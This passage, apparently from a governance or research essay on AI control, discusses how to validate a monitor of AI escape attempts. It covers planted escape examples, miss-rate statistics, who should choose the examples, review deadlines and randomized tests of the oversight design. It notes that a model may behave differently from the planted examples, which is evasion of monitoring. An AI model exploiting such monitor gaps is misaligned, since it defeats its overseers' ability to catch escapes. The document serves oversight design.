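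Nobody has tested a pre-agreed sign of failure for this purpose either, though it should make a bad result harder to explain away. A monitor that meets the limit of one miss in 300 could still miss up to about 1.6% of such attempts, at 95% confidence, and the model may behave differently from the planted examples. The owner should not choose the examples, for the same reason that the searchers' managers should not choose the planted faults in an audit.

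The review date has the least evidence behind it. A fixed date prevents an old approval from lasting indefinitely, but it can encourage a hurried review just before the deadline. The company could discourage this by requiring the owner to record what it has learned since the last review and what it has changed as a result. If nothing has changed after several reviews, a new set of planted escapes would help show whether the reviews have become a formality.

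A company that runs many exercises could also test the whole design. It could use the design in 20 of 40 comparable exercises, chosen at random, and have the same outsiders plant configuration errors in all 40. If staff found no more errors with the design than without it, and found them no sooner, the company should change the design.
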